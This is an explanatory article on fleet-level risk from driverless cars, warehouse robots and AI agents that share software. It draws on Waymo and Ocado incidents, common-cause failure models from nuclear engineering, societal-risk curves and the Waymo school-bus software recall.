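# Fleet-level risk from robots and vehicles that are each individually safe

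## What makes one robot safe, and what a fleet adds

Fleet-level risk is the probability and size of harm from a whole group of robots, driverless cars or drones, rather than from any one of them alone. A fleet here is a set of units that share software, an operator, supporting services such as maps and remote staff, or the floor or street they work on. Engineers and regulators have mostly judged such machines one at a time, checking each against limits such as a maximum speed, a maximum contact force, a minimum distance or a tolerable failure rate. A unit that meets all its limits when judged alone counts as individually safe. Research on fleets draws on reliability engineering, which has long studied safety devices that fail together, and on control theory and traffic research, which study machines that disturb one another.

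On 6 December 2025, two empty robotaxis (driverless taxis) belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, touched while turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco. A third robotaxi coming downhill could not get past, and a resident who wanted to leave was stuck too. In a local television report, KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo described "minor contact at low speed". By the usual measures of a single car, this was a very minor incident, but it still blocked the street. Waymo said it was still looking into the contact, so one of the cars may have had a fault.

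Warehouse robots have done more damage. In warehouses run by Ocado, a British online grocer, robots drive on top of a grid of stored crates. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), three of them collided in July 2021 and started a fire. Nobody was hurt, and the damage covered less than 1% of the grid. But about 800 staff had to leave the building, and London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters at the scene. One defective robot may have caused this incident too, in which case better testing of individual robots might have helped.

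So the question is whether limits that hold for one unit still protect people when there are many. Sometimes they do.

### The fleets, and what ties them together

Robotaxi fleets have the best public record. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo discloses little about where the cars are, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September 2026: more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens in newer cities such as Denver. Which number matters depends on the failure. The number of cars in one city matters for a traffic jam, while a bad software release could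 reach all 4,000.

Warehouse robots work much closer together than cars do, often under one central dispatcher. Drones share airspace and radio links. Legged and humanoid robots are newer to commercial work, and many run on large learned models that one developer supplies to every unit. Totals for these machines are harder to establish than Waymo's, but risk often depends more on how many units share one floor, network or software version than on the total.

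Some of these ties come from over-the-air updates, which are new software that an operator sends to its units over a network. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KTVU that Waymo's engineers can patch a fault and then immediately update every vehicle. This is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn one by one, but a new fault could reach every vehicle the same way. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on robot safety, point out that a permanent network link creates security and privacy risks, but that without one, shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

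Remote assistance staff respond to a vehicle's requests for help from a distance, without driving it. The minimal risk condition is the state, usually a stop, that an automated vehicle enters when it cannot continue safely. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car on an ordinary day. But during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

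### Three meanings of "individually safe"

People who call a robot safe may mean that it stays within physical limits, fails rarely enough, or meets a standard. Each of these claims leaves out something different.

A physical envelope is a set of bounds on speed, force, pressure or distance. For robots that work beside people, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, *From bits to atoms*, 2026). An envelope is easy to check, because an inspector needs only one robot and a measuring device. But forces from several robots can add up. If the limit is 100 newtons and two robots each press the same person against a wall with that force, both robots comply but the person bears 200 newtons. An envelope also deals badly with harm that involves no contact. For example, a robot standing still in front of a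 fire exit is well within every limit on speed and force. Alt and colleagues similarly argue that existing robot standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

A failure rate is a count of bad events divided by hours or miles. Waymo's is again the best example. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. This is strong evidence about ordinary road safety, but only on the kind of roads the cars have driven. Analysts have objected that these are all pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) notes.

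A failure rate doesn't show timing, so twelve failures spread over a year give the same rate as twelve in the same minute. Waymo's margins of error have the same limitation because the company computes them from the Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent of one another. That is reasonable for everyday collisions but would be a poor guide to a software fault in every car. Four million miles driven in one week on one software version are closer to a single trial of that version, under that week's conditions, than to four million separate trials. Waymo's rate also includes only crashes in which something touches its own vehicle, to match police records, so it would not count a ten-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

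A maker that says its robot conforms to a safety standard is claiming to have looked for hazards in a prescribed way and reduced them. Feng and colleagues sort the standards for robots and vehicles into three families. Functional safety standards (IEC 61508, ISO 10218) cover broken components and software errors. Physical safety standards (ISO/TS 15066, ISO 13482) cover contact between robots and people. Behavioural safety standards (UL 4600, ISO 21448), which are still being developed, cover bad decisions by a machine in which nothing has broken. If the maker draws the boundary of the system around one robot, every other robot is part of the surroundings, and the hazard analysis will be only as good as the maker's guess about how those others behave.

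### Harm per year and harm per event

The expected harm from a fleet is the average number of victims per year. This figure is useful, but it is the same for one accident with a hundred victims as for a hundred accidents with one victim each. Safety engineers therefore distinguish individual risk, the chance per year that a particular person is harmed, from societal risk, the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people each one harms.

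Societal risk is usually shown with an F-N curve. *Societal Risk Assessment* (Pattenden, 2011), a paper on explosives stores, defines it as the frequency F of events with N or more fatalities. As an example, two imaginary fleets operate in a city of one million people, all equally exposed. Fleet A causes one fatal accident a year on average, always with one victim. Fleet B causes a single-victim accident every two years (0.5 per year), a four-victim accident every 20 years (0.05 per year) and a disaster with 100 victims about every 333 years (0.003 per year).

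| N | Fleet A: events per year with N or more victims | Fleet B: events per year with N or more victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.553 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 5 to 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

Both fleets kill an average of one person a year. For A that is 1 × 1, and for B it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.003 × 100. Adding up F in the table for every N from 1 to 100 gives the same number, because an event with k victims is counted in exactly k of those rows. Individual risk is also the same, at one in a million per person per year. The fleets differ only in the shape of their curves. B has fewer fatal accidents than A, but its curve has a long tail to the right.

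British regulators have made the value judgment that rare accidents that kill many people should count for more than their share of the average. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into intolerable, tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, has separate diagrams for individual and societal risk. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE asks that decisions on safety spending reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". One British benchmark treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. Fleet B would exceed that limit by a factor of 15, and fleet A would be within it.

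The benchmark was meant for single industrial sites, and there is no obvious reason to apply the same number to a fleet spread over a city. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out that the criteria vary widely even among hazardous industries. They differ partly in the slope of the line that separates tolerable from intolerable risk. On logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that an accident with ten times the victims must be ten times rarer. A steeper line requires it to be rarer still, which builds in an extra aversion to disasters. For robot fleets, N can count vehicles stalled at once or people cut off from help instead of deaths. Those measures are closer to the harm in the San Francisco cases.

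### Three ways in which a fleet adds risk

A fleet can add risk through more exposure, shared causes and interaction. The argument for judging units one by one holds only when the added risk comes from exposure alone. The argument is roughly that if each unit causes accidents at a rate of at most r, a fleet of n units causes at most n × r, so the fleet is tolerable if that total is.

Greater exposure means more units, miles and hours. Waymo reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week in early 2026. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that comes to about 2.7 injury crashes a week. Five times the driving would bring about 13. Human drivers covering the same distances would go from about 15 a week to about 75, so the robotaxis' crash rate relative to human drivers would stay the same. If robotaxi trips replace human-driven ones, this growth reduces total injuries.

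Shared causes of failure can make large simultaneous failures much more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day, so the fleet averages four stalls a day. If the cars stall independently, there are eight or fewer stalls on 98% of days, and the chance of 100 on one day is below 1 in 10^99. Now suppose that a tenth of each car's stalls come from a cause that stops every car at once (reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor). Each car's chance of stalling and the fleet's average stay the same, so testing a single car could not distinguish this fleet from the first. But all 4,000 cars now stop together once in 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years, and the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 2 to 40.

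Growing the fleet to 20,000 cars doesn't make the shared failure more frequent, but the failure then stops all 20,000. On an F-N curve for stalled cars, more exposure raises the line, and a shared cause extends it to the right. The tenth is an invented figure, and real shared causes often affect only part of a fleet. Still, concluding that many units almost never fail together because each one rarely fails requires their failures to be independent, and identical software is a good reason to doubt that they are.

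Interactions between robots undermine an earlier step in the argument, the rate r itself. Suppose n robots share a warehouse floor, and every pair has the same small chance q per year of colliding or blocking each other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of such events per year is q × n(n − 1)/2. Ten robots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so ten times as many robots produce 110 times as many expected events. A test of a single robot can measure r correctly for that robot but can't measure this added risk, because with n = 1 there are no pairs and the formula gives zero.

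The square law is a worst case. If the floor area grows in proportion to the fleet, each robot meets about as many others as before, and the total number of encounters grows only in proportion to the fleet. Waymo's cars are thinly spread on average, as Herger's figures for Los Angeles work out to roughly three per square kilometre, but they converge on depots, popular kerbs and dead ends. KTVU reported that several Waymos in San Francisco's South of Market district briefly stopped traffic in both directions because one car was having trouble getting into a garage.

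### How recent surveys pose the question

Writers on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, have begun to raise fleet-level risk, mostly in passing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) speculate briefly in *Embodied AI*, a survey for policymakers, that a swarm might get caught in a logjam and run people over by mistake while trying to free itself. They don't estimate how likely this is.

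Feng and colleagues come closer to addressing fleet risk. They divide an embodied system into four layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom to cloud services at the top. The top layer includes update channels and the models shared across a fleet. They mainly argue that faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin. However, most of their examples follow a fault within one machine, from a sensor to a decision to a motor. Fleet risk also depends on how faults spread from one machine to the next, or from one server to all of them.

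Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) address this risk most directly in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*. They distinguish deterministic harm, which has a traceable cause and can usually be reproduced by engineers, from emergent harm, which arises when every robot works as designed but the group still produces a bad result. Harm from brakes that overheat and fail to stop a robot in time is deterministic. Their examples of emergent harm include warehouse robots that deadlock together and delivery robots that change how pedestrians move through a city. Because real data on such events are scarce, they propose simulating thousands of warehouse layouts and training models to recognise the signs of a coming deadlock. They have not shown that this works for fleets. Their only worked example is a single humanoid in a kindergarten, which must put objects down at least 10 centimetres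 from the edge of a table.

The distinction between deterministic and emergent harm is useful, but it is not the same as the distinction between one robot and many. Odinokov and Yavorskiy correctly list a software defect that triggers unintended motion as deterministic harm, since an engineer can find the line of code and reproduce the fault on one robot. If 4,000 robots run the same code, the harm is still deterministic, with a single traceable cause, but it is also a fleet-level failure. "Emergent" fits the deadlocks and traffic jams that come from interaction. Shared causes need a different analysis, much of which reliability engineers worked out before robotaxis existed.

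## How shared causes of failure change the risk

Nuclear engineers took shared causes of failure seriously early on, because their plants rely on backups. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps, any one of which is enough, and each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a million. If 5% of each pump's failures come from something that stops all three, such as a bad batch of lubricant, all three fail together about 1 time in 2,000, even though each pump still fails only 1 time in 100.

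The methods that engineers developed for finding such causes carry over to robot fleets fairly well. The numbers mostly don't.

### Causes, couplings and exposed groups

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more items within a short time because of one shared cause. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. If a technician sets every pressure sensor in a plant too high, the wrong setting is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that one person, following one procedure, maintained all the sensors. Rausand recommends finding coupling factors by looking for similarities in design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment or location. Robotaxis in a single city's fleet share nearly all of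 these.

How short "a short time" is depends on the case. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a room that has become humid. Every detector is more likely to fail, but the failures may be far enough apart for a repair crew to replace one detector before the next fails. For stalled robotaxis, the relevant time might be the hour it takes to tow one away. Many definitions also exclude cascades, in which one item's failure causes the next. A car that stops because the car ahead has stopped is part of a cascade, even if the resulting jam looks like one produced by a shared cause.

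The standard procedure comes from NUREG/CR-5485, a guide the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1998. It starts with a rough screening, moves to a close study of causes, and ends with detailed calculations. For a warehouse with 1,000 robots, analysts would start with a logic model, usually a fault tree, showing which combinations of failures lead to harm. They would then identify groups of components that could fail together. An NRC report that draws on the guide describes these as components, usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, with a high potential for failing from the same cause. Robots on one software version would form one such group and robots that use one charging station another, and a robot can belong to both. A first calculation with deliberately pessimistic figures would show which groups could matter, and the analysts would drop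 the rest.

For the groups that remain, analysts study root causes, coupling factors and defences, such as physical separation or different suppliers. They add each shared cause they can name to the fault tree as a separate event. In one of Rausand's examples, two pressure sensors both miss a dangerous rise because solids have plugged the pipe connection that feeds them, so the plugged connection becomes an event in the tree. The failure of a warehouse's central dispatcher would be added in the same way. Analysts group the shared causes that are too numerous to model one by one and estimate their combined effect from past events.

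That estimate takes judgment. If a report describes one failed pump and a second that was running badly, an analyst might give 90% weight to a single failure and 10% to a double failure. Analysts also have to adjust records from plants with more or fewer pumps than their own. Finally, they calculate the risk and see which groups and causes contribute most to it.

The same NRC report also warns that uncertainties in the modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure, enough to affect regulatory decisions. It calls for better guidance on how to choose the exposed groups and how to treat failures that affect several reactor units. A fleet analyst could easily overestimate risk in a similar way by putting every robot of one brand into a single group, regardless of software version and location.

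### Three models of how many units fail

The beta-factor model is the simplest and, according to Rausand, the most widely used. It splits a unit's total failure rate λ into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = λ_independent + λ_common, with λ_common = β × λ

The beta factor, a tenth in the earlier robotaxi example, is also the probability that, when a unit fails, the cause is shared. The model assumes that a shared cause always makes every unit in the group fail, so in a group of m units, either one fails or all m do.

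Rausand also points out that because the model keeps the total failure rate λ fixed, a defence that lowers β raises the calculated rate of independent failures. In reality, removing a shared cause lowers the total. The correction is easy, but Rausand says people often forget to make it.

The alpha-factor model allows any number of units to fail. Here α_k is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k units fail, and analysts can estimate it by counting. Suppose that records for a group of four pumps contain 100 failure events: 95 with one failed pump, three with two, one with three and one with all four. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03, and α₃ and α₄ are 0.01 each. The probability that one particular set of k units fails is

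[k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q

where Q is a unit's total failure probability, C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 units that fail with it, and α_t is the average number of units that fail per event. (This is the version for units that are all tested together.)

Applied to the same records, the beta-factor model overstates how often all four pumps fail together and leaves out events in which only two or three fail. The 100 events contain 108 pump failures, 13 of them in events where more than one pump failed, so β would be 13/108, or 12%. But the model treats all 13 as part of four-pump failures, which implies 3.25 such events when only one occurred.

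Nuclear risk studies in the US mostly use the alpha-factor model or a similar one. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer variant that builds specific causes of failure into the estimates. This would suit fleets, where a flooded depot and a bad map would stop quite different sets of vehicles. But the number of parameters grows with the size of the group, from three independent values of α for four pumps to 999 for a fleet of 1,000 robots, and nobody has the data to estimate that many.

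The binomial failure rate model needs only a few parameters for a group of any size. It assumes that shocks strike the group from time to time and that each unit then fails with probability p, independently of the others. A shock stops exactly k of m units with probability C(m, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(m − k). A separate rate covers "lethal" shocks, which stop every unit. In a large fleet, non-lethal shocks nearly all stop a similar number of units. With 1,000 robots and p at 0.1, almost every one stops between 70 and 130. This might describe a heatwave that overloads batteries at random, but it poorly describes a blackout that stops every car in one district and none elsewhere.

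### A thousand robots

In a fleet of 1,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, the expected number of failures is 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. If the robots fail independently, the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is about 2.4 in 10^17, too small to expect such a day even once in the age of the universe.

If β is 1%, each robot's chance of failing from the shared cause is 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million per day, and under the beta-factor model all 1,000 robots then fail together. The expected number of failures is still 0.1 a day, with 0.099 from independent causes and 0.001 from the shared one. But a day with ten or more failures is about 40 billion times more likely than if all failures were independent.

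A failure that happens on one day in a million would happen about once in 2,700 years in a single fleet, but about once in 27 years across a hundred such fleets, each with its own shared cause. The shared cause would also be very hard to notice in advance. It accounts for 1% of robot failures, but those failures happen 1,000 at a time, so only about one failure event in 99,000 comes from it.

An operator learns little about the risk of a fleet-wide failure from ten years of records without one. With no events in 3,650 days, the usual 95% upper bound on the daily probability is about 3/3,650, or 8 in 10,000, which is eight times the total failure probability assumed for each robot. The record would be enough to rule out very frequent fleet-wide failures, but not to distinguish a β of 1% from a β of zero.

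### Why a larger fleet does not average the risk away

Insurers like large numbers of customers because independent losses average out. How far this works for a fleet depends on the correlation between its units. Let L_i be the harm from robot i on a given day, with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the harm from any two robots. The variance of the average over N robots is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

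Var(average) = (1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As N grows, 1/N goes to zero and the variance approaches ρσ². The variance therefore shrinks towards zero only if ρ is zero. When ρ is positive, increasing the fleet size cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

In the robot example, let L_i be 1 if robot i fails on a given day and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of L_i is about p, the daily failure probability. The covariance between two robots' failures is about βp, because nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, which occurs with probability βp. So the correlation ρ is about βp/p = β, or 0.01.

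| Robots | Variance of the average if independent (in units of σ²) | Variance with ρ = 0.01 (in units of σ²) | Number of independent robots with the same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.109 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0110 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 99 |

A fleet of 10,000 is hardly steadier than 100 independent robots, and a fleet of a million would be no better than 100 either.

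Variance is still a poor indicator of the risk of disaster. In the fleet of 1,000, the shared cause raises the standard deviation of the daily number of failures only from 0.32 to 1.05, even though it can make every robot fail at once. An F-N curve, or a direct estimate of the worst event, is more informative.

### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

In the reactor, the pumps are backups for one another, so one failure does almost no harm but three may do a great deal. Robots in a fleet usually each do their own job, so the direct loss is roughly proportional to the number that fail. If the harm is proportional to that number, the shared cause doesn't change the expected harm, and someone who cares only about average harm would have no reason to spend money on reducing β.

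Harm often grows faster than the number of failures, partly because stopped robots need the same crew. Suppose a crew can clear ten robots an hour. A robot that stops alone waits six minutes, so 1,000 robots that stop on different days wait a total of 100 hours. If all 1,000 stop together, the last one waits 100 hours and the combined wait is about 50,000 hours, which is 500 times longer for the same number of failures.

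This kind of delay grows roughly with the square of the number of stopped robots. The average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so correlation between failures increases the expected harm by raising the variance. For the 1,000 robots, the expected square of the daily number of failures is 0.11 if they fail independently and 1.11, about ten times greater, if a shared cause accounts for 1% of failures (β = 1%).

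The arithmetic of the three pumps also applies to a district with three roads out, because the roads are backups for each other even though the cars are not. An ambulance can get through unless stopped cars block all three roads.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. The tenth car to stop in a street that is already blocked adds little, and if most harm were of that kind, bunched failures would do less damage on average than scattered ones. Analysts therefore have to work out how each type of harm grows with the number of failures. Delay and loss of access are likely to rise steeply at first and level off once everything is blocked.

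### From pumps to software

Two pumps of the same model differ slightly in wear, assembly and history, so a shared weakness may stop one this week and the other next year. Copies of the same program are identical, so any latent fault (a defect that is present but has had no effect yet) is in every copy. This doesn't necessarily mean that β for software is 100%.

A latent fault causes a failure only when some condition in the world triggers it, so the number of robots that fail together depends on how widely the trigger occurs. The table below compares three hypothetical faults, each present in all 1,000 robots. Each fault gives every robot a 1 in a million chance of failing per day.

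| Trigger | Robots that fail together | How often | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date that the software handles wrongly | 1,000 | Once in 1,000,000 days | 0.001 |
| Low sun through the windows of one of ten warehouses | 100 | Once in 100,000 days | 0.001 |
| A crate in an unusual position | 1 | Once in 1,000 days | 0.001 |

In the third case, failures from a fault in every robot look like independent failures, and the first one warns the engineers in time to fix the other 999 robots. In the first case, the engineers get no such warning. The recalls of driverless cars described in the next section fall between these extremes.

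The share of a fleet's software failures that have a common cause (β) depends as much on where and in what conditions the robots work as on the code. The same release could have a low β in a fleet spread over many countries and a high one in a fleet concentrated in a single city. Robots running identical code can also behave differently. Two robots in the same room have different camera angles and sensor noise, so a fault near the edge of a learned model's ability may affect only one of them.

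This is one reason why engineers can't simply reuse beta values estimated for hardware. Rausand describes the method in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, in which engineers answer a checklist of about 40 questions on matters like physical separation, maintenance, training, temperature and humidity. The resulting β is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the computers that decide when a safety system should act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Physical separation protects two sensors from the same fire, but it doesn't stop two copies of a program from mishandling the same date.

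The checklist is also meant for safety systems with a few redundant channels, and there is no obvious way to extend the result to 4,000 cars. A beta factor is a fraction of a failure rate that engineers assume to be fairly steady. This is reasonable for valves, which fail at similar rates from year to year, but a software release can add or remove a fault in every robot overnight. Years of records for the old version may then be of little use. Diversity, which the checklist covers, could help with software too, though independently written programs may not fail independently.

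A more cautious approach is to list the shared triggers and estimate, for each one, how many robots it could affect, how often it occurs and how long the robots would be out of action. NUREG/CR-5485 recommends modelling known shared causes explicitly. For software, this should make up most of the analysis, with a beta factor used only for the shared causes that are not modelled explicitly.

### Theorems for fleets of software agents

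Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, turn several of these ideas into theorems in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They define a fleet as many AI agents built on one underlying model, and their examples are agents that write code, sort patients and handle financial transactions. The mathematics doesn't depend on the type of harm, so it can apply to robots wherever the assumptions hold.

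The first theorem is about a common shock. Each agent's harm is the sum of two parts: a shock of size M, which strikes with probability p and on average reaches each agent at full strength, and an independent part with mean μ. Nagaraj and Lee measure the risk by expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If τ is the share of cases left out (here 0.95) and p is no greater than 1 − τ, then in a very large fleet the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

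M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

In the illustration, M is 1, p is 0.03 and μ is 0.15. The expected harm is 0.18, but as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall levels off at 0.75. Without the shock, it would fall to the average of 0.15. The variance formula has the same kind of floor, but expected shortfall covers only bad outcomes.

The height of the floor depends on how far into the tail one looks. In a very large fleet with the same failure rates as the 1,000 robots, the shared cause would raise the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of days to only about a fifth above the average. Over the worst one-millionth of days, the expected shortfall would be the loss of the entire fleet. A regulator who chose the 95% level because it is conventional would hardly notice the problem.

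#### Agents that react to one another

Now suppose the agents interact, so that each adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm of the others (this λ is not the failure rate above). Nagaraj and Lee prove that this multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, both the average and the floor double. Without a common shock, a constant λ raises a large fleet's average harm but doesn't make that harm less predictable, because the independent parts still average out.

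The result changes if λ rises in bad conditions. In the illustration, no agent shares a model or tool with any other, but λ is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 in a stressed state that occurs 3% of the time. The expected harm is 0.173 and the expected shortfall is 0.292, and adding more agents doesn't close the gap. The agents do badly at the same time because they share the conditions in which they react to one another, so using a different model for each agent wouldn't help.

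Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it for AI agents. It seems more plausible for robots, since one robot's delay hardly affects the others on a nearly empty warehouse floor but holds up several more on a crowded one. But the theorem assumes that the response is proportional to the average of the others, which leaves out thresholds such as deadlock, where the robots keep moving up to a certain density and then stop.

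#### What partitions can do

Partitioning means dividing a fleet into parts that can't affect each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that its value depends on how the harm arises. For failures that spread from agent to agent, let R be the average number of others that each failed agent brings down. If R is below 1, outbreaks stay small. If R is above 1, an outbreak that takes off reaches a fraction S of a large fleet, where S solves

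S = 1 − e^(−RS)

At R = 2 that is about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated parts caps an outbreak at 20%, and 16 parts cap it at 5%, if it starts in only one part. The partition also has to cut every route between the parts. If one channel contributes 0.8 to R and a second contributes 0.4, neither could cause a large outbreak alone, but together they raise R to 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the fleet. The theorem assumes that links between agents are random. Robots that pass on trouble mainly to their neighbours would have a different threshold.

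Partitioning a fleet into more groups reduces risk more slowly when agents react to each other more strongly under stress. In the illustration above, the gap between expected shortfall and expected harm falls from 0.12 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. Even this slower reduction requires each group to face independent conditions. A citywide blackout would put all the groups in that city under stress at once.

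Partitioning a fleet doesn't protect against a common shock if every part still runs the faulty software. Under Nagaraj and Lee's theorem on irreversible harm, the only remedies are preventing the harmful action and reducing the fraction of the fleet exposed to the shock. In their illustration, the floor is 0.304 when every agent is exposed, and halving the exposed fraction lowers it to 0.157. Better detection has no effect because they assume it comes too late to stop the action. That assumption fits a collision that is over in half a second, but not a car stopped across a junction, which staff can still move before an ambulance needs to pass.

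The formula also assumes that the unexposed agents face no common shocks. In practice, they would probably run other software with its own faults. If the 1,000 robots were split into two halves with independent shared causes, each as likely as before, the expected number of failures would stay the same. Losing 500 robots at once would happen about twice as often as losing all 1,000 did before, and losing all 1,000 would become extremely rare. The split therefore reduces expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of failures, but not if harm is proportional to that number.

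Every number in these illustrations is invented, as Nagaraj and Lee say. They consider the problem of estimating real values largely unsolved, because a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none. They add that a hidden shared factor, contagion and mutual reaction can all produce the same pattern in a fleet's total harm, so nobody can tell from the total alone which was at work. Robot operators can often learn more by replaying one robot's sensor records through the same software to see whether it fails again with no other robot around.

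## One software fault in every vehicle

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Texas law, for one, requires drivers to stay stopped until the bus has finished its stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the fault in enough detail to trace it from the code to the vehicles' behavior on the road.

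### From a code change to a school bus

Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path. The fault came from combining the new predictions with the old rule, which was sensible and had not caused this behavior with the old predictions.

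Every car got the same combination because Waymo develops its software once and copies it. Much of a modern driving system is trained rather than written by hand, but the logic is the same. Developers typically pool data from many cars, train a model once and install the result everywhere. If the data contain too few examples of a stop arm seen from an awkward angle, no car in the fleet will have learned to recognise it any better than the others. (Waymo's report mentions no gap in training data in this case.)

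Validation doesn't add variety either, because engineers test one release rather than 3,000 separate drivers. Suppose a car encounters the trigger for a fault once in 10 million miles. A test of one million miles has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, which would then be installed in every car. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter the trigger about every two and a half weeks. Testing with 100 cars instead of ten wouldn't help unless it added miles or different conditions, because all 100 would run the same code.

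Engineers commonly check that the software on a machine matches the approved version bit for bit. This catches corrupted copies and tampering, but it also means that any fault in the approved version is copied exactly. A bad batch of bolts might affect only a few cars in a hundred, but Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect. It gave the same percentage for the 1,212 vehicles in an earlier software recall (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

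Waymo installed the August release widely in mid-September. The first known case, which Waymo identified later, was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations from the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fault entered the fleet within weeks, but the citations came at a rate of fewer than two a week. A car failed only if it met a stopped bus and misjudged what the bus was about to do, which usually happens to one car at a time.

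### School buses after the fix

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to correct the fault before its next regular software release, and it installed the correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the work was finished. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

The best public count of violations comes from Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras. In a November 2025 letter, the district counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* gives the period as 19 August to 14 November. The district was alarmed that five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. But the installation ran until 17 November, so some or all of those five cars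 may still have had the old software.

The change seems to have helped in Austin, but it clearly didn't end the violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January 2026, five more in about two months. That is roughly 0.6 a week, down from 1.5, although the schools were closed for part of that time and the numbers are small. Another car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

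At least one of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer, which a recall of the prediction software could not have corrected. On 12 January a Waymo stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote assistance worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

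In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. This doesn't contradict the Austin figures, which sound better, because the fault had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA could draw on up to a year of driving afterwards. The weekly rate of incidents could therefore have fallen even though most came after the fix, but nobody outside the company can work out the rate properly without knowing how often the vehicles encountered buses. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

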